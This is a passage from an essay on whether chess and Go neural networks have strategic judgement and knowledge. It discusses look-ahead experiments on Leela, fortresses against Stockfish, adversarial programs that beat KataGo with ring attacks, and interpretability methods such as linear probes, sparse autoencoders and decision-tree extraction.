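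A better network also improves play with search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report in *Chessformer* (2026) that a new network design added over 100 points to Leela's rating with search, and that Leela then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. But Stockfish was still ahead on one rating list in April 2026, by 3,652 to 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

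Puzzles are a poor measure of strategic judgement because they mostly test tactics. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a training method that raised a searchless network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point, to 94.9%, without making it stronger in games. A fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through, is a better test because looking further ahead only finds more positions in which that side still seems to be winning.

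Monroe and Chalmers describe a fortress that Leela built in a game against Stockfish. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish scored the position at +7, although +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. In a single run, Monroe and Chalmers's largest network gave a draw a probability of 76% and put 93% of its policy on the only move that held the position. The network's designers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur. But the network correctly judged a position that Stockfish's enormous calculation got wrong, which is hard to explain if the network contains only a compressed version of that kind of calculation.

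### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may still calculate with the outside search switched off. Its early layers could work out a likely continuation, and the later ones could use it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a transformer from Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The transformer has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between the squares.

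In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as a move, the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect how much probability it gives to the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They changed one detail of a position, such as removing a piece, so that the best move was different, and ran the network on both versions. Then they ran the original again, but replaced the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the changed version. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, the original numbers must have carried information that the network was using to choose it. They chose changes that had little effect on a weaker network, so that the test would pick up more than simple patterns.

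The square of the third move was unusually important. Replacing that square's numbers about two-thirds of the way through the network had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the square of the first move and the one the researchers had altered, had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

This could still mean that the network picks out h4 as an important square without connecting it to the knight move. But Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. When they set the single number that controls this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a simple probe on the network's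 internal activity to predict the square of the third move. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

This is strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not that it usually does. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and the weaker network did not, because these were likely to need look-ahead. They also studied only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares different lines, as a search does.

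Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer sequences. He found traces of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, though his probe predicted it much less accurately than earlier moves. He also studied positions with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the information about the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so the network seems to consider both lines to some extent.

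The network looked ahead much more strongly in some types of position than in others. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, as in the knight sacrifice, and especially when the sequence ended in checkmate, but it hardly mattered in some other types of position. A general method for looking ahead should not depend so much on which squares the moves share. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

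The network may find the right move by looking ahead and still choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the same Leela network's activity after each layer directly to the output to see which move it would have chosen at that point. The last three layers raised its rating from 1,117 to 2,268. But in thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move and the final output favoured a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

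Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and got similar results, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that the later layers biased the network towards safe play, so they adjusted the activity in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment corrected the network's answer in 519 and made a correct answer wrong in 129.

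A preference for safe moves is a kind of strategic judgement and usually a good one, but in these puzzles it was wrong and the look-ahead was right. The network therefore seems to contain both judgement and look-ahead, and researchers can weaken one without removing the other. The evidence is limited because Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on only one network and measured safety with old hand-written terms from Stockfish.

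A newer Leela network sometimes fails even when looking one move ahead would be enough. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Any program that checked every legal move would have found the checkmate, so whatever look-ahead the network does is much less reliable than an ordinary search.

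The evidence of planning is clearer in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that was trained on Sokoban but had not been given a search algorithm or programmed to plan. They reported in 2025 that it represents the route it will take and the directions in which it will push the boxes. When they changed these representations, the network's moves changed accordingly.

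These Sokoban networks are recurrent, which means they run the same layers repeatedly and can take extra steps before moving. Researchers have found that they solve more puzzles when they get those extra steps. One would expect this from calculation, since more time helps someone who is working out a sum but not someone who remembers the answer. Leela's network always runs its 15 layers once, so nobody can test it this way.

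### Where judgement ends and calculation begins

Even if Leela's network looked ahead in every position, it would still need judgement, because most chess positions are undecided after seven moves and it would have to evaluate the position it reached. For example, if the importance of a blocked rook depends on the next thirty moves, the network would still have to judge the rook after looking seven moves ahead. Puzzles are convenient for these experiments partly because a sequence that ends in checkmate needs no further evaluation.

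Much of a network's judgement came from calculation, because training moved its policy towards the results of searches. It is still judgement when the network uses it without repeating those searches, just as a child who has learned that seven eights are 56 no longer adds up eights. The third premise depends on whether the program can tell good positions from bad ones without working out the consequences again, and to a large extent it can.

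The line between judgement and calculation is still not sharp. Suppose a network responds directly to an arrangement in which a knight sacrifice on g6 allows checkmate on h4. This is recognition if the network learned the arrangement as a whole, but closer to calculation if it combines separate information about the knight, the pawn and the rook. A network could do some of each, and Cruz's results suggest that Leela's does. It would therefore be a mistake to describe a program's strength as, say, 60% judgement and 40% calculation. The evidence supports the weaker claim that networks have a good deal of judgement and that search makes it much more effective.

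Human masters also combine the two, and psychologists have tried a rough version of the same test on them by limiting their time to calculate. Julio Kaplan's games while adding numbers were an informal example. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings. This suggests that fast recognition explains much of the difference between stronger and weaker players, although five minutes still allows some calculation, and people who calculate well may also calculate quickly.

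Comparing AlphaGo Zero's network with a professional is unfair to the network, which gets one pass through its layers while the professional can spend minutes working out a fight. Nobody can switch off a person's look-ahead completely, but a professional who had to choose every move at a glance would probably play well below her usual level and lose to the network. This fits Morse's opinion that KataGo's advantage over Shin lies in judgement, although KataGo also needs its search to play as well as it does.

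## Whether judgement with blind spots counts as knowledge

Someone can judge well and still lack knowledge, if they are right for the wrong reasons. In Plato's *Meno*, a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets there as well as a man who knows the way. Socrates says knowledge lasts longer than correct opinion because the person who has it has worked out why it is true. Training does not require a network to work out such reasons. Gradient descent keeps any pattern that predicts the results of the training games, and a pattern that only happened to accompany winning may fail in other kinds of games. Similarly, a network trained to detect disease in medical scans may learn to recognise the scanner instead.

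Many philosophers think Socrates asks for too much. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can say nothing about the process. On that view, KataGo's network could know who is winning as long as its scores are right often enough. Laurence BonJour objected by imagining a clairvoyant who is always right about where the president is but has no reason to think he has such a power. BonJour thought it would be irrational for the clairvoyant to trust his hunches. Go professionals, unlike the clairvoyant, have years of results to justify trusting their intuition. KataGo's users also have a record of its results, which looked excellent until 2022.

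### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose sole purpose was to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, but by playing a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would not make. It started with random parameters and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters.

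The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under Tromp-Taylor rules those stones count as alive, so KataGo lost games that human players would have said it had won. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

A later adversary, trained against KataGo with the new rule, found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a long chain of stones that closes into a ring, usually around one of the adversary's own groups, and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

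| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any person, and ten million take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but it is too slow to rely on as a defence.

The adversary plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. An Elo rating cannot represent this, because it puts every player on a single scale. People can also use the adversary's trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games, with no help from a computer. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur. He also won after giving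 the bot a head start of nine stones, whereas Shin, playing a later version of KataGo, needed a head start of two to win his series. Other players have used the trick against several other strong Go programs.

### Why rings cause trouble

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion of the attack, KataGo's developer David Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a row of stones has three liberties at one end and one at the other, a stone in the middle receives a 3 from one side and a 1 from the other, which add up to the correct total of 4. But if the row closes into a ring, the totals can travel around it and the network may count the same liberties again. A group with four liberties might then seem to have eight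 or twelve, and look safe when it is about to be captured.

Wu was a little over 70% confident that something like this was happening. His best evidence was that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring and left the other important features alone. He also estimated that large rings of this kind matter in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training barely penalises a method that fails on them.

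If Wu is right, the objection has a point, because KataGo's network learned a substitute for counting liberties that works in nearly every game but fails on ring-shaped groups. A beginner who has learned to count each empty point once can count a ring's liberties correctly, so here an explicit rule does better than the learned judgement. The mistake is mostly tactical, since anyone can tell by counting whether a group is about to die, but it also ruins the network's strategic judgement, because a player who misjudges a huge group will be wrong about who is winning.

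### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. Within months, the original adversary hardly ever beat the new networks when they used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other was a new network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which information passes mostly between neighbouring points, and Wu had suspected that this was part of the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer instead, which can connect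 distant points directly. New adversaries beat every version, in each case with rings:

| Network | Simulations per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round network, won 81% of games against it when the network used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096.

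The transformer's failure counts against the idea that convolutional networks are the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never have a reason to try a ring. This fits the rest of Wu's explanation, that the network was trained on too few rings. In another discussion, *Beyond the board*, he adds that ring positions vary enormously with the size of the ring, the liberties of every group nearby and much else. Training on some kinds of ring position has not taught the network to handle the others, though human players find the variations about equally easy.

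Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones when it needs to take one back, even though a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. The network's input includes the repetition rule in force, but its predictions stayed the same when Wu changed the rule in these positions. The rule almost never affects who wins, so training did little to teach the network when it does.

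It is unclear whether KataGo still has trouble with rings. According to KataGo's training site, the main training run switched to transformers in late August 2026, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than KataGo, so its losses are a reason to test the new networks but don't show how they will do.

### Blocked positions in chess

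Stockfish has similar trouble with fortresses. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish, playing White against Leela, rated its position as practically won. Leela gave up its queen and then guarded every square where White's queen and rooks could get in. McShane says people can easily see that White cannot make progress. Stockfish eventually sacrificed a rook to try to break through, but this failed, and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

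Leela predicted the fortress, so learned evaluations do not always fail on fortresses. The forum post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* claims that Leela does no better than other engines on such positions, which seems too strong given this game and Leela's earlier fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish 18 and 19 have come out since, but no one seems to have published a test of either on this position.

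An engine can also misjudge a blocked position and still play it perfectly. Datta's *CHESS#1244* describes a position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black has far more material but cannot break through. Engines score it as winning for Black, but an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws, probably because its scores, like TD-Gammon's, can be wrong and still rank the moves correctly. In Ryle's terms, the engine knows how to draw the position without knowing that it is a draw. The wrong score is harmful earlier, when a player has to decide whether to enter the blocked position.

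In ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, proposed a rule for recognising fortresses. If an engine's best moves all have exactly the same score and that score stays stable, there is no win. The rule takes a minute to learn and might identify many fortresses, but someone using it could also mistake a very slow win for a draw.

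### Whether the replies work

One reply is that human experts have systematic blind spots too, and we still credit them with knowledge. In a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić and his colleagues, strong chess players looked at positions with a familiar checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Many missed the shorter one, although similar players found it when the familiar one was not available. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the solution they already had. Whole communities of experts can also share a mistake, as when chess players trusted the Horwitz and Kling defence against two bishops for over a century before Thompson's table refuted it.

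This shows that having a blind spot is compatible with having knowledge. But people seem to repair theirs more easily. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who understands the ring attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it, while KataGo kept losing after training on many examples. Shin's series gives a small illustration. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that a single unusual move in the first game made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game and won the next two within days. However, this is only one player, and being surprised by a move is not the same as having a blind spot. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because KataGo could not learn between games. Nobody has been able to play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster, which might expose serious blind spots in human play too.

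Another reply is that a player only has to be reliable in positions that normally arise. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Average performance is enough for a professional who uses KataGo to study ordinary games. But an opponent chooses half the moves and can make rare positions common. Large rings are very rare in ordinary games, yet the adversary used them to win most of its games.

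In a similar case that Goldman discussed in 1976, a driver looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, but the area is full of painted fronts that he could not tell from barns. Most philosophers say he does not know it is a barn, though he would know it somewhere else. By this standard, KataGo's judgement of a position might be knowledge in a game against Shin but not in a game against Pelrine, even with every parameter the same. People accept this kind of result in other cases, odd as it sounds. A shopkeeper who can tell real banknotes from ordinary fakes no longer knows that a note is real once a very good forger moves to town.

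The best reply is that rare failures show that knowledge is limited rather than absent. Engineers know a great deal about bridges from Newton's laws, which fail near the speed of light. If KataGo's weakness is limited in this way, its judgement should be sound where there are no large rings, and on the whole it is. Its scores recover when someone breaks the ring, and its May 2024 network was stronger at ordinary Go than its December 2023 network, although both lost to ring attacks. The third premise therefore holds if it means that the network judges reliably in the kinds of games strong players play, but not if it means that the network understands why groups live or die, because anyone who understood that could handle a ring.

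### Gaps that nobody can look up

Physicists can say where Newton's laws fail, but nobody can predict where KataGo's judgement will fail. If a programmer had written the method of counting liberties that Wu describes, a colleague reading the code could have asked what happens when the stones form a ring. Forgetting to mark the points already counted is a common programming mistake that one test would expose. Written rules, especially long ones, also have unexpected gaps, but people can check them case by case, which nobody can do with a network's parameters or a professional's feeling for shape.

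People have to search the network's play for gaps, and rare gaps are hard to find that way. KataGo came out in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it for years, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited its weakness in ring positions before them. The network's own scores did not reveal the weakness, since it was most confident when it was wrong. Checking it against other strong programs would not have helped much either, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged ring positions when Wu tested them.

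Training an adversary is a better way to search, because the adversary looks for positions where the program loses instead of waiting for them to come up. But an adversary tends to settle on the first weakness it can exploit, and if it finds none, it may only have needed more training.

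## What can be read out of a trained network

An adversary can reveal where a network fails but not what it has learned, so researchers study its internal activity. They may try to name a concept the network represents, such as king safety, explain its choice of move in one position, or replace it with rules that produce equally strong play. So far, they have named concepts in networks for chess, Go and Hex and partly explained a few chess moves, but they have replaced networks with readable rules only in much simpler games. The fourth premise, that people still cannot state as rules what the system has acquired, would be false only if researchers could replace a network for a game like chess or Go with rules that produce equally strong play and are short enough to learn.

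### Linear probes

When a network evaluates a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer contains information about danger to White's king. She collects thousands of positions, labels each one "in danger" or "safe", and records the layer's activity **z** for each. She then trains a linear probe,

*g*(**z**) = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

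The probe multiplies each number in the layer by a weight from **w**, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability with σ. Training changes **w** and *b* but not the network. If only two weights are nonzero, 1.2 and −0.8, and the layer's corresponding numbers are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.6. With *b* = −1, the total is 0.6, so the probe gives a 65% probability that the king is in danger. For a concept with a graded score, the researcher leaves out σ.

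High probe accuracy means little without controls. A probe with enough weights can fit almost any labels, so the researcher tests it on new positions and checks that it fails to predict random labels. A probe can also succeed because the answer is easy to read from the board, as with "White has a queen", so the researcher also trains a probe on the network's input, and perhaps another on a network with random parameters. The original probe is evidence that the network learned something about the concept in training only if it is more accurate than these.

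The probe also has to be simple. A large network used as a probe could itself learn to judge king safety from the positions of the pieces, so its success would not show that the network being probed had learned to do so.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Thomas McGrath and colleagues used this method in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They divided AlphaZero's network into 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, and saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the total score. They programmed another 116, many of them narrower, such as whether a player has a fork or can capture the enemy queen. A computer could label any position for each concept, so they could test them all at every block and at many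 stages of training. The positions came from 100,000 human games, though AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself.

For graded concepts, they measured accuracy as

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the concept's true score in a position, *g* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average score. A probe that always predicted the average would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. For Stockfish's total score, *r*² was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. A simple weighted sum of AlphaZero's activity therefore accounts for over three-quarters of the variation in a score that people wrote by hand.

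Many concepts became much easier to predict at around 32,000 steps, only 3% of the way through training. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material began to help predict the estimates at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

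Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, examined games between copies from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps often lost because it misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His description fits the probe results fairly well, so the probes seem to have detected changes that affected how AlphaZero played.

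Different concepts appear at different depths in the network. Information about checks and queen captures builds up over the early blocks, partly because each layer combines only neighbouring squares and a bishop's long diagonal crosses many of them. The opponent's checkmate threats get easier to predict throughout the network. But for threats in general and for Stockfish's measure of material imbalance, accuracy peaks early and then falls sharply. The later blocks may no longer use this information, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

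Some concepts, a disproportionate number of them about pawns, were hard to predict anywhere in the network. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. The probe may be the cause, because a penalty in its training pushed most of its weights to zero, and a concept that depends on many pawns probably needs many weights. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concept.

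The probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe predicted Stockfish's score least accurately. In all twelve positions where the prediction was much too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search continues until the exchange is over, but AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate the position halfway through.

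### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently in training from that of human players over history. In McGrath and colleagues' 135 recorded games from before 1800, nearly all the players began by moving the king's pawn two squares. Top players gradually adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all twenty legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down as it trained.

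The researchers measured this variety in bits, using the same measure of uncertainty that ID3 uses to choose questions. The early human games had 0.33 bits, about the same as choosing equally among 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, this had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits, or 20 moves, and three training runs ended between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, or about seven or eight moves. Its final figures are probably somewhat high because training deliberately added randomness to its choices.

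Separate training runs also produced networks with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that players have studied for centuries, two of four runs strongly preferred the Berlin defence for Black and the other two preferred the traditional reply. Experts long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. If so, some of what a network has learned is a habit of choosing one good move over another, and there may be no strategic reason to state.

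### Probing Stockfish

Stockfish allows a more direct comparison because for a while it contained both a hand-written evaluation and one learned by a neural network. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) tried to predict the network's scores in 100,000 positions from the concepts in the hand-written evaluation. Even with the best weight for each concept, the weighted sum explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores.

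King safety was one of the biggest differences between the two evaluations. The hand-written king-safety term covered weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the enemy's attacking pieces. It was less than a quarter as important for explaining the network's scores as for explaining the hand-written ones. In positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, while the network's assessment was more realistic. The network also recognised forks and mating attacks that the hand-written evaluation could find only by searching.

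The network seems to represent king safety better than the definition Stockfish's developers wrote down. The probes don't show what that representation is, because they only measure how closely the network's activity matches an existing definition. Stockfish's definition matched poorly.

### Why a decodable concept may not be used

A probe can find a concept that the network does not need. Suppose White nearly always has a strong attack when Black's king is in danger. A probe could then predict the danger from a network that represents only the attack.

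In their 2024 paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson roughly measured how useful particular concepts are to Stockfish's network. They trained new versions of the network, each without any positions that contained a particular concept. For example, the training data for one version left out positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the positions, and they used its rating loss as the measure of the concept's usefulness.

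| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last loss is too small to distinguish from chance, as expected for a concept the researchers invented to be useless. Probes on the normal network predicted the bishop and knight pairs about equally well, although losing the bishop pair did twice as much harm. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on a network that had never trained on a position containing the concept. In those cases, we can infer very little from the probe's success about what the network learned from the concept.

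The drop in the probe's accuracy when a concept was missing from training was a better guide to that concept's importance. For a probe that was a small neural network, this drop correlated at 0.92 with the Elo loss, compared with 0.73 for accuracy alone. But the comparison covered only six concepts, and removing positions may also have removed other useful examples. The method also requires training a new network for every concept, which would take a great deal of computation for AlphaZero.

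Linear probes can also miss information. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training continued, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The reconstruction showed that the information was still there, and a more complex probe could find it.

Pálsson and Björnsson describe a study in which Nicholas Tomlin and colleagues took keywords from written commentary on Go games and looked for them in a Go network. The keywords, which stood for more abstract ideas, were easier to find in later layers, while simple patterns of stones were easier to find in earlier ones. In Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, Charles Lovering and colleagues found that AlphaZero-style search discovered concepts during self-play before the network had learned to represent them. One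 would expect this order if the network learns from the search.

Even a perfect probe would not give anyone a rule to play by, because its formula refers to numbers inside the network, not to kings, pawns and squares.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without any labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applied the method to language models trained on chess and Othello, describes it as approximating a layer's activity **x** by

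**x** ≈ **b** + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> **d**<sub>*i*</sub>.

Each **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how strongly it is present. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises using many features at once, so a typical position has only a few active features out of thousands. A person then looks at the positions where a feature is most active and tries to identify what they have in common. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends this to sequences of moves, because a plan may not be visible in a single position.

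In the most thorough attempt so far to interpret a chess network, Lin and colleagues replaced the calculations in all 15 layers of a Leela network with sparse approximations. These had nearly half a million features of two types, with at most 30 of each type active per square in any layer. Three chess players rated how consistent the features' meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5. One type averaged 4.15 and the other 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual units.

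Lin and colleagues also wrote and tested a rule for what each of about twenty features represented. A feature for an enemy knight matched its rule perfectly. More interesting features matched less well. One seemed to represent the square where the enemy queen threatened checkmate, but only 67% of its activity fitted that description, and it was active in only 10% of the cases that did fit. The network may divide such threats into finer types that have not been identified. The researchers could not interpret some features at all.

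Sparse autoencoders don't always improve on studying the network directly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that every interpretable feature from its sparse autoencoders was already visible in one of the network's own channels, usually at least as clearly. Most of this work is on chess and simpler games. Applying sparse autoencoders to KataGo, which plays Go, would be especially interesting because researchers could look for a specific mistake, its trouble with rings of stones.

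### Explaining one move

Lin and colleagues used their features to study the checkmate in one that Leela's network missed. The network gave the move a probability of only 28.8%. The queen captures on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it. Three features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers pushed the network's activity strongly away from these features, the probability of the capture fell to 0.7%.

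Another feature marked squares that a black rook defended. It was active on g7 but correctly inactive on h7, where the rook could not recapture the queen. Copying this feature's activity to h7 reduced the probability of the capture to 9.3%. So part of the explanation is one any chess player would give: the bishop protects the queen and the rook can't take it.

The mistake itself is harder to explain. Switching off a feature for White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the checkmate, raised the probability of the right move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network treat the queen as well protected where she is, and so makes it less likely to move her. But when they directly weakened the feature that seemed to represent this protection, the probability rose by less than four percentage points, so their explanation seems to account for only a small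 part of the pawn's effect.

Sandmann and colleagues instead read off the move that each layer would have chosen. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers would have chosen simple captures, the ninth a check and the twelfth a quiet rook move, before the final output gave the correct knight sacrifice. This list of moves resembles a player considering and rejecting ideas, but it does not explain why the choice changed between layers.

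Explanations like these can be true and useful without providing a general rule. Knowing that the g2 pawn caused the network's mistake in one position doesn't let anyone predict which pawn will cause a mistake in the next. The approximations also leave out part of the network's calculation, which could matter in other positions. In some layers they account for little more than 60% of the variation in its output.

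### Turning a network into a decision tree

Someone who wants rules could ignore the inside of the network and train something readable to imitate its choices. The best-known method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It produces a decision tree like ID3's, but the examples come from a trained network:

1. The network plays, and the program records each situation with the network's choice.
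2. The program trains a decision tree to predict those choices.
3. The tree plays, and the network says what it would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these examples, trains a new tree and repeats the process, keeping the tree that plays best.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations that the network would have avoided, and the first set of examples doesn't cover them.

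VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the choice matters. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the network's estimate of the future score after action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is its estimate for the best action, the weight is

*V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*).

If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9, the weight is 1, but if the worst is worth 2, the weight is 8. A small tree can then use its few questions on decisions where a mistake would lose many points.

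In the video game Pong, the tree matched the network's perfect score of 21. It had 769 nodes, made up of 384 questions and 385 possible answers. That is several pages of rules, too many to use during a game but possible to study. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes was enough, and an automatic check found a case in which it would miss the ball. A similar check for rings would have been useful for KataGo.

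But Pong mostly requires getting the paddle to the right place, and the researchers gave the tree seven well-chosen numbers about the ball and the paddle. A Go position has 361 points, and nobody knows which few numbers would be enough to judge it. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried a version of the method on Connect Four. Their tree predicted the winner correctly about 81% of the time when it learned from a network, and 79% when it learned from the results alone. The gain was modest, and each question in the tree was a weighted sum over the whole board, which is much harder to read than an ordinary yes-or-no question.

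A large decision tree, like a large network, may still encode a short rule. Suppose each node of a tree can test only whether a particular point has a stone. The tree then needs 1,024 leaves to determine whether ten points contain an even or odd number of stones, although the rule can be stated in one sentence. So if a tree trained to imitate KataGo had a billion nodes, the reason might be that trees are a poor way to represent Go knowledge.

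### Strategies written as code

Computer code is a better language for this, because a few lines can count stones or follow a chain across the board. Language models can now write such code, test it in games and revise it. In *AutoHarness* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had a small model write complete strategies as code for 16 one-player text games. The finished programs played without the model and on average scored higher than much larger language models that chose each move themselves. A person can read such programs. However, the researchers compared them with general-purpose language models, which are often poor at games, and not with networks trained on each game.

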